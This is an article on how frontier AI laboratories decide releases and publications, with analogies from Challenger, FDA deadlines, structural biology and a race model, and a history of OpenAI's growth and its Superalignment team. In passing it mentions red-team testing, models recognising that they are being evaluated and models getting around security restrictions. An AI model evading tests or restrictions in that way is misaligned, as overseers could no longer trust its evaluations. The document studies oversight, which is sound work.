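# Organisational growth, research culture and release practice at frontier AI laboratories

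## How a laboratory decides what to publish and what to release

A frontier laboratory is a company, or a division of one, that trains some of the most capable AI models. The cutoff is a convention, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets it to include general-purpose models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The leading American examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, through its London-based division Google DeepMind; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; xAI, which Elon Musk founded; and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All five are now large businesses or parts of one, and people inside and outside them disagree about how this has affected their caution.

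Outsiders can judge a laboratory partly by how it decides which models to release and which papers to publish. A release decision determines whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards the company makes a model available. Publication review is the internal approval a researcher needs before publishing a paper. In a group of twenty, the people who built a model can make both decisions in a meeting. In a company with thousands of employees and paying customers, many people handle test results and drafts, and it matters a great deal which of them can stop a release or a paper.

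### From the end of training to launch

Most of a laboratory's rules for release are in its safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they share elements such as timetables for testing, conditions for halting development and some form of oversight, but stressed that each policy is unique. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because it specifies who advises, who decides and who can overrule. OpenAI notes that the framework's two central reports are similar to ones Anthropic uses.

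The safety review is the set of internal tests, reports and approvals a model must pass before release or wide use by staff. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a review before moving from one stage to the next, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The checks have also been moving earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward.

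**Capability tests.** Once a version of the model is ready, the company's own safety staff measure what it can do. At OpenAI they concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the model's ability to speed up AI research. Before testing, they set the score that would signal possible danger. They then run automated tests with the strongest settings and the best available tools, on a version that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a slower study by human experts. OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users keep finding better ways to draw them out.

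A test result can change what a laboratory has to do next. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The finding obliged OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards.

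**Attempts to provoke harmful behaviour.** A model's abilities don't show whether it will misbehave when someone tries to trick it or leaves it to work alone. Red teamers, who may be staff, hired specialists or other AI models, try to make it misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers three methods: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers look for misconduct. It also discusses the difficulty that a model may recognise when it is being tested.

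At OpenAI, some of this testing must be finished before employees can use the model in their daily work. 日本時事新聞 reported that testers look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replay records of past work from Codex, the company's coding assistant. The model then leaves its isolated environment, and employees use it with the internet, internal messages and the company's source code within its reach. OpenAI learns how the model behaves in real work this way, but it also exposes its own systems to the model.

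**Outside testers.** OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it gave more than 100 outside red teamers access to successive versions of GPT-4o over several months before its launch in 2024. Together they spoke 45 languages. Such testers work by invitation. Under its framework, OpenAI brings in independent evaluators if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and "when available and feasible". Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who share non-public information with assessors usually do so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessors' work.

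Under these arrangements, an outside tester can therefore give a warning but cannot stop a launch. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a trial of a closer arrangement in November 2026. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's models and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Those protocols will be hardest to apply when OpenAI does not want a finding published.

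To prepare safeguards for a release, engineers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers (smaller programs that flag or block harmful exchanges), and set up monitoring that can lead to account bans. For a model with dangerous abilities, OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists each plausible route to severe harm, the safeguard against it, how well that safeguard works, and what risk remains. The company's Safety Advisory Group can recommend launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose different conditions.

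A system card, or model card, is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for releasing the model, but says it may redact or summarise these to protect intellectual property or safety. The law now requires some reporting, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet requirements in California and the European Union. A card normally appears with the launch, so readers can use it to criticise the decision to release a model but can hardly use it to prevent the release.

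OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto over launches. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and can accept any remaining risk or decide without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. Only the chief executive and the board can therefore stop a launch outright. Everyone earlier in the process can slow a launch by asking for evidence, or can record an objection, but how much protection this gives depends on whether the chief executive and the board listen.

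At launch, the company can still choose how widely to release the model. In a staged release, it gives the model to a few selected users first and widens access later. Governments can also ask for this. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, because of security concerns. Iterative deployment is OpenAI's term for releasing models early and improving safeguards as problems appear in use. Both approaches are gradual and can look alike from outside, but the reasoning differs. A developer who stages a release holds the model back from most people until there is evidence that it is safe enough. Iterative deployment is based on the expectation, which is probably correct, that some of that evidence will come only from ordinary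 use, and the developer accepts that users will meet some of the faults first.

A company can also call off a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

### How a paper leaves the company

Much of the public evidence about publication review comes from reporting on Google. Typically a manager reads the draft, then colleagues check it for trade secrets, and lawyers or communications staff may also read it if the subject is sensitive. These reviewers can approve the paper, ask for changes, delay it or refuse it. Researchers submit the paper to a journal or conference only after approval, so the independent scientists who judge its quality see only what the company has allowed out.

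Requests for changes can alter a paper's message. The Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin described a Google paper on recommender systems, which choose what to show a user. The draft linked these systems to "political polarization", but the published version instead said they could promote accurate information and fairness. In another paper, on understanding a foreign language, the authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes at the request of company reviewers, according to a source.

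Delays and refusals to publish are harder to see from outside. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper deserved publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, drawing on the same reporting, states that some papers are never published, including some with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models. According to the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that the changes help researchers by making matters clear early on.

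Laboratories have good reason to review papers before publication, because a paper could help someone build a weapon or give a rival the results of years of costly work. But the same reviewers may be weighing both public safety and the company's commercial interest, and these conflict when a paper finds that the company's own product is unsafe. OpenAI has a separate procedure for reporting misbehaviour by its models, which it set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, along with six reports of such behaviour. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree, according to 日本時事新聞. Employees therefore know who makes the decision, though it stays inside the company.

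### Three pressures

Fast growth in staff and products is the most obvious pressure on these procedures. More products mean more launches to check, and new employees do not know why their predecessors set a rule. Researchers who study industrial accidents use the term "production pressure" for deadlines and output targets that compete with time for checking. OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in its 2025 framework. It wrote that it could now release better models more often than ever, and so needed automated tests that keep up, with occasional deeper studies. That is a sensible response, though it probably also means less human attention for each release. Growth can also strengthen the procedures, because revenue pays for specialist reviewers, round-the-clock monitoring and outside testers that a small research group could not afford.

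Companies also merge or split research groups. This can move reviewers away from the people and systems they are supposed to check, or leave a task with nobody in charge of it. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that when Google decided to move a 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department, critics feared for the team's access, independence and ability to detect threats. But a merger can also put one named person in charge where two groups had each assumed that the other was checking. Even a move like Google's could in principle help if reviewers no longer reported to the managers whose launch they were judging, provided they kept their access to the models.

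Groups inside one company also compete for computing power and credit. Training and testing use the same scarce chips. If managers reward the group that ships first, each group has a reason to skip slow tests and keep awkward results from colleagues. But a rival group also has a strong motive to look for flaws in a model it did not build, and a company that lets it do so gets a second opinion from people who understand the technology.

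These pressures usually arrive together. A laboratory may double its staff, merge two groups and face a strong new competitor in the same year, while its models become more dangerous and governments begin to ask questions. If it then releases a model with less detailed documentation, the timing alone does not prove that the merger was the cause. Better evidence of the cause would be that a reviewer lost access, staff shortened a test to meet a deadline, or a decision passed to somebody else.

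### Reading the sources

Company statements are the best evidence of what the rules are, but they tend to leave out how the company applied them in a particular case, including how long the reviewers had, who objected, and whether an executive overrode the advice. Brundage and colleagues write that public information about tests rarely includes the precise conditions or shows whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. An admission that embarrasses the company deserves more weight than a reassurance. OpenAI's misconduct reports count as admissions, although OpenAI's staff choose which incidents to report.

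Leaked memos and messages are useful in a different way, because staff wrote them for colleagues. They can establish what somebody knew and when. But whoever leaked them chose which ones to leak, and a written warning seldom shows whether a manager answered it or fixed the problem soon afterwards.

Anonymous employees can describe what no document records, such as the mood in a meeting or the reason a paper stalled, but readers cannot check their motives or how much of the company they see. Other employees' silence does not mean that they are content. DeepMind staff in London told The Washington Post that a broad ban on disparaging the company kept them from voicing concerns publicly, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian retelling, *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026). Google says that it does not hold former employees to the clause and that new recruits now sign different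 terms, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers want Google to change the old contracts too.

Former employees can often speak under their own names, so their reputations are at stake. But they have no direct knowledge of what happened after they left, and some have a grievance, work for a competitor or own shares in the laboratory. They are also unrepresentative, since researchers who are satisfied with the safety review have less reason to resign and talk to a reporter.

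The accounts of DeepMind's six-month embargo on Slashdot, in the trade press and on a personal blog all go back to one Financial Times story, so the number of articles is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. That story cited two people with knowledge of the matter as its source for the need to win over several colleagues.

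## What studies of other organisations say about growth, mergers and haste

Few companies train frontier models, and most are too young to provide statistics on how growth, mergers or haste affect safety. Researchers have studied these pressures for much longer in spaceflight, nuclear power, drug regulation and academic science. Their findings suggest what to look for inside an AI company, though much of the theory comes from investigators explaining disasters afterwards, and some of the measurements are disputed.

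### How NASA came to launch Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. The forecast for the launch was below freezing, and engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had feared that the seals would fail in the cold. They argued against the launch in an emergency teleconference with NASA the night before, but managers overruled them.

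In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the people who approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account and applies it to AI companies.

Her explanation starts with production pressure. NASA had already postponed the launch several times, and the pressure gradually reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had once needed to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but by January 1986 anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe. The Thiokol engineers had good reasons to worry but no proof.

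Engineers had also been finding erosion in the seals after flights for years, and they documented it openly. But those shuttles all came home, and people at NASA took each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept departures from a standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. A safe return showed only that such damage was not always fatal, and the earlier flights were a poor guide to a launch on a colder morning.

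Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's divisions unintentionally keep information about risk from the people who make decisions. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many teams at NASA and its contractors shared the work on the shuttle, and that some of them knew about the danger. But no one put the separate pieces of knowledge together in time. NASA's safety engineers also reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch.

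In Vaughan's account, accidents can happen without anyone knowingly doing wrong. She contrasted this with the popular picture of an executive who weighs the cost of an accident against the profit from going ahead and decides to take the risk. If she is right, an auditor who checks only whether staff followed the procedure may well find no violations.

Barkett and colleagues see similar patterns in two other disasters. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, operators had got used to handling small faults informally instead of reporting them systematically, so nobody with the authority to act learned of the problem. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after Boeing employees had done much of the certification work that the American aviation regulator nominally oversaw. Barkett and colleagues therefore add the loss of independent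 oversight to Vaughan's list.

Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of these processes in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But investigators mostly study organisations that have had accidents. An organisation that lets its standards slip without having an accident leaves no inquiry report, so nobody knows how often this kind of drift ends in disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the same limit applies to their own three cases.

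### Organisations that stay safe under pressure

Some organisations do dangerous work at speed for years with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, and the usual examples are aircraft carriers and air traffic control.

According to Kroll and colleagues, people in such organisations treat small irregularities and near misses as information about the state of the whole system, whereas NASA's staff came to accept them. People in these organisations value maintenance as well as invention. Their responsibilities overlap so that they check one another's work, but everyone knows who makes the final decision. After a failure, they try to improve the system before they blame anybody, which makes it easier to admit mistakes. They also hold premortems, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons, so that people can voice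 doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme assures the quality of work on submarine hulls. Kroll and colleagues write that since the programme began, only one submarine it covered has been lost in an accident. The Navy had relaxed the programme for that submarine, the USS Scorpion, by cutting safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service faster during the Cold War. One loss cannot prove that the cuts caused it, but the theory of production pressure would predict such a loss.

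In site reliability engineering, which Google developed, leaders at software companies agree in advance how much downtime a service may have. If a service uses up this allowance, called the error budget, engineers can hold back new features until the service is stable again. Executives can often override the delay, but the company makes this deliberately difficult and requires a review afterwards. Because leaders commit to the budget before they know which launch it will delay, engineers don't have to win the argument each time. Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, think companies can bind themselves this way because outages hurt their own business. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they expect only outside pressure such as regulation to be enough.

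A company cannot simply copy these habits. Kroll and colleagues repeat a warning from the sociologist Susan Silbey that engineers tend to treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. Experiments on teams have found that appointed devil's advocates have little effect when their colleagues regard the dissent as a formality. Staff who are asked for more documents may fill them in without changing anything else. Critics need access to the relevant information, protection from retaliation, and the ability to influence the decision. Ratings of AI companies' risk culture therefore deserve some caution to the extent that they rely on published policies.

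The research on high-reliability organisations is also mostly descriptive. Researchers choose organisations with good records and list their habits, but some careless organisations may have the same habits. The research is better evidence that organisations can stay safe under pressure than that any particular practice keeps them safe.

### What haste does to quality

In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biology, a field in which quality can be scored objectively. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their models in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The database records key dates in the work and how well each model fits the experimental data. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that takes extra time to improve its model risks losing that credit to a rival.

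Hill and Stein could not observe how worried each team was about rivals, so they used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would attract, reasoning that important proteins draw more competitors. Using 16,215 structures from university and company laboratories, they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th. Those at the 90th percentile were about 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race, from a base of around 6%. Teams finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

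To test whether important proteins are just harder to model, Hill and Stein controlled for size and complexity, which reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. They then looked at 4,219 structures from publicly funded consortia, which aim to cover as many proteins as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their results. Quality there fell much less steeply as importance rose. After subtracting the consortia's pattern, Hill and Stein attribute to competition a quality gap of 0.4 standard deviations and a time saving of over four months. The same researchers also did worse work on their promising proteins than on their other ones, so the gap can't be explained only by careless people choosing glamorous subjects.

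In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Some were told that a rival was almost certainly working on it, while others were told that this was very unlikely. The first group expected to submit their paper after 11 months, compared with 17 months for the second. The difference in planned quality checks was much smaller, at 3.4%, perhaps because scientists are reluctant to admit skipping them. A wider survey of 8,237 scientists found effects in the same direction in almost every field.

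Structures that were actually in a race scored almost the same as the rest, which fits the argument less well than the other results do. Hill and Stein reply that scientists rush because of the rivals they fear, many of whom never appear in the data. That is plausible, but it means much of the argument relies on indirect measures of competition.

Later teams usually fixed the poor structures, at a cost that Hill and Stein estimate at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. SIEPR's *Race to the bottom*, a policy brief on an earlier version of the study, suggests reducing the reward for coming first. Some journals already do this by agreeing to publish work even if a rival has just published the same finding.

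Drug approvals are closer to a release decision, because officials must judge whether a product is safe enough for the public. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs until 1992, when Congress let it collect fees from drug companies in return for deadlines of six months for priority drugs and twelve months (later ten) for others. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals clustered just before these deadlines. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth.

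Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs after approval. Compared with other drugs, those the FDA approved in the two months before its deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning (a severe safety warning on the label) and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They suspect that the damage happens late in the review, when officials should be working out the label and the plan for managing known risks.

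The FDA has disputed this line of research since Carpenter and two co-authors published a first study in 2008. The agency said it could not replicate their numbers, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported. Carpenter admitted that they had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports his corrected figures, in which 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is roughly 13 drugs against 11, so a few disputed records can change the result considerably.

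In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported that the larger 2012 study had clear errors in its data and left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting for both, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist and so had a stake in the answer, but the criticism is reasonable. For instance, a drug with worrying data may take longer to review and so be more likely to run up against the deadline.

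Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoid this difficulty by studying informal deadlines. They found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of the month and before major national holidays. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) puts the December surges at about 20% of all approvals. Cohen and colleagues linked the drugs approved in these periods to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. A holiday doesn't affect how dangerous a drug is, although reviewers may still choose which files to finish before it. Haste at the end of a review probably lets some problems through, but the FDA data are too contested to show how many.

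### A race between teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and must trade speed against safety. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

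A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, perhaps because nobody knows how hard the problem is. If one of *n* teams reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI is now more dangerous by *ε* in those cases too. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

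*s* × *e* / *µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the answer is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

If *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, then with two teams *s* = 2/2 = 1 and there is no risk of disaster. With five teams, *s* = 2/5 = 0.4 and the risk is 60%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Halving the enmity, *e*, between the five teams raises *s* to 0.8 and reduces the risk to 20%.

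Information usually makes the race more dangerous. If teams know their own capability but not anyone else's, the weaker ones cut safety to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is, and at *e* = 1 it can afford only as much safety as its lead. A leader with a capability of 1.5 and a closest rival at 1.1 would choose *s* = 0.4. These are the risks of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, again with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

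| What the teams know | Two teams | Four teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 60% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 61% | 67% |

Adding teams can reduce risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. A larger field makes a strong team more likely to win, and strong teams do not need to cut corners. At *µ* = 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

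In most situations, though, fewer teams are safer, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. In the example above, merging five teams into four lowers the risk by six to ten percentage points. But the model treats the merged team as a single decision-maker. Vaughan's work suggests a drawback that the model omits, because a larger organisation has more divisions and longer reporting lines between the engineer who sees a problem and the executive who can act on it. Hiring can have a similar drawback. Kroll and colleagues recall a classic software engineering finding that adding programmers to a project often slows it down because coordination becomes more complex.

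Merging two groups inside one company also leaves all the rival companies in the race. In the model, this would help mainly by reducing enmity between the groups, but groups with the same owner should already have little enmity unless managers make them compete for credit.

The model concerns what teams know about their rivals' progress, and a team that learns how close its rival is has a reason to hurry. This is compatible with the research on accidents, in which secrecy is a danger because it can hide flaws that would give a team a reason to stop. Companies could in principle share what they know about hazards without revealing their progress, but in practice a system card covers both an AI model's risks and its abilities.

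### How well the comparison fits AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that all of these mechanisms operate at AI companies at once. The companies compete with one another while the United States competes with China. When a model passes its tests and its launch causes no disaster, people take this as proof that the model and the tests are sound. Safety teams, product teams and executives have different information and incentives. The companies also write and enforce the safety frameworks that are supposed to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report to someone outside the chain of managers responsible for releases, and to have the authority to stop a launch. They would also require positive evidence of safety before each step of a staged release, so that nobody has to prove harm to stop the release.

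Kroll and colleagues reach similar conclusions, starting from the view that established safety engineering applies to AI despite its newness. They argue that a benchmark score describes one component, while accidents often come from how components, people and incentives interact. They list safety reviews without a veto as one symptom of bad incentives. OpenAI's framework also has safety reviews without a veto.

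Neither paper measures whether standards are slipping. A company that loosens a rule may be drifting, or it may have learned that the rule was useless. Barkett and colleagues concede this and propose a test. If a company is learning, its policy changes should follow new evidence about safety, and if it is drifting, they should follow its competitors' moves. Anyone can apply this test to the published versions of the frameworks, but the results will be hard to interpret when a rival's launch and an important safety finding fall in the same month.

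AI companies resemble the other settings most closely in their timing. A launch date acts as a deadline, and being first brings a large reward. Work on safeguards and documentation also comes late in the process, the stage at which Carpenter and colleagues suspect haste did the most harm at the FDA. But unlike a drug company, an AI company usually decides for itself whether its product is ready. It can legally postpone a launch, but normally no independent official can make it do so.

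Deviance is also harder to define in AI. Engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring and compare it with a specification. AI companies have few such settled standards, so common industry practice tends to become the standard. Without them, a strange answer from a model may be a warning or may mean nothing.

Mistakes in AI are sometimes easier to reverse than NASA's were, since NASA could not call back a shuttle after launch. A company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, much as biologists later repaired poor protein structures. This supports releasing early when the likely harms are small and easy to see, but the argument is weak when users have already downloaded the model or a single failure could do severe damage.

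The race model fits AI companies less well than the other comparisons do. It has one finish line, but AI companies release new models repeatedly and can examine each other's products. It also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. A company may gain from being careful if its customers want reliable products, and a company that fears lawsuits or regulation has another reason to be careful.

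AI companies also know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They employ large safety teams, and several publish extensively on what could go wrong. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness will not prevent drift if the organisation's structure stays the same, though they admit this is hard to verify.

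## OpenAI from 2022 to 2025: from research laboratory to consumer company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. It had a few hundred employees when it released ChatGPT as a "research preview" on 30 November 2022. Some of its senior researchers had already left to found Anthropic. By late 2025, OpenAI was running one of the world's most popular consumer products, and most of its employees had joined after ChatGPT came out.

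Press reports put OpenAI's staff at about 770 in November 2023. The company had a little over 1,000 employees in May 2024 and more than 3,000 a year later. By its own figures, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 500 million in the spring of 2025 (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*) and 800 million in October 2025.

OpenAI's main models in these years were GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024), o3 (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025). Alongside them it built paid subscriptions, an API for other companies' software, image and video generators, a research assistant, the coding agent Codex and a web browser. Fortune (2024) reported that new employees often had backgrounds in product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier employees came from AI research or safety.

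### An engineer's year inside

Calvin French-Owen, a co-founder of the software company Segment, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 until the summer of 2025 and described the experience in *Reflections on OpenAI* soon after leaving. After a year he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues, and nearly everyone in leadership was doing a very different job than two or three years before. He thinks this change alone explains about 70% of the departures among leaders, which suggests that not every resignation was a protest.

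French-Owen writes that "everything breaks" at that rate of growth, including internal communication, reporting lines, hiring and the way the company ships products. When he arrived and asked about the next quarter's plan, colleagues told him there wasn't one, although OpenAI later introduced quarterly plans. Researchers chose their own problems, and small groups started projects without asking permission.

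This led to a lot of duplicated work. Three or four prototypes of Codex were circulating before the company decided to launch one. French-Owen saw about half a dozen software libraries for jobs such as managing queues, because each team decided how to build things without a central committee. The main server code became a dumping ground, and the automated checks on new code failed more often than he expected.

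He mostly admires this way of working. Good ideas could come from anyone, and leaders tended to rise because they had such ideas and carried them out. But he observes that researchers probably won't work on a problem they consider boring or already solved. Safety testing involves much repetitive work, so a laboratory where researchers avoid such work needs managers who will assign it.

Codex is French-Owen's main example of speed. In November 2024, OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025. The following spring it merged two teams, in what he calls a slightly chaotic way, and they built the product in seven weeks. The group had about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing, and a product manager. When they needed help to meet the launch date, two experienced ChatGPT engineers joined the next day. French-Owen worked until 11 or midnight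 most nights, and five of the team stayed up until 4 a.m. on the day of the launch. In its first 53 days, Codex produced 630,000 public pull requests (proposed code changes).

French-Owen doesn't describe the safety review of Codex, so the seven weeks show that OpenAI built it hastily but give little indication of how carefully anyone tested it. He defends the company on safety in general, writing that many people worked on it and that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing. The safety work focused more on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm, biological weapons and political bias than on theoretical ones such as an AI seeking power. OpenAI published little of this work, and he thinks it should publish more. He also credits the company with making its best models available to ordinary people, not just large corporate customers.

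He was a product engineer who saw the safety teams from outside. But he had already left the company and criticised it frankly, so his praise is more credible than a press statement.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

OpenAI had a formal safety review before ChatGPT existed. Microsoft, its largest investor, wrote in 2023 that the two companies had set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release, and the board reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

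Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division who resigned in April 2024, told The New York Times that such procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. In the NZ Herald's reprint of the story, his example was a new version of Bing that Microsoft began quietly testing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was not yet public. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

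Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, replied that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. In a later version of the story, reposted on the Lowdown Blog, the Times wrote that Microsoft "initially denied" the claims, which suggests that the company later changed its answer. OpenAI responded more generally that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate.

Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had begun testing a chatbot in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". Fortune (2023) reported that Indian users seemed to have encountered the chatbot months before its strange behaviour made headlines elsewhere. But a user's complaint can't show which model the chatbot used, and Kokotajlo's account of the missing approval was second-hand. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article.

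OpenAI may have been the more cautious partner. According to an agency summary in Lokmat Times, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing too early. If both reports are right, OpenAI employees saw the danger, but the companies' joint board did not act on it.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI created two new safety teams in 2023, alongside an older division that dealt with harms such as bias and misinformation. The Preparedness team tested models for dangerous abilities. The Superalignment team, announced in July, looked for ways to control future systems more intelligent than any human. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

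The team never got close to that share, half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It received a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Sources told Kahn that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back more ambitious ideas.

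The vagueness of the promise was itself a problem. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. Under the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise when it closed the team after ten months, but the closure meant the team would never receive the remaining computing power.

A board crisis in November 2023 had weakened the team's position. The non-profit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because they did not find him "consistently candid" (Olson, 2026, *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*). Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and then publicly regretted it. He and several other directors left the board, and he never went back to work, so the team lost the one leader with enough influence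 to argue for its budget. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to computing power got worse after the crisis, while another said the problem had existed from the beginning.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

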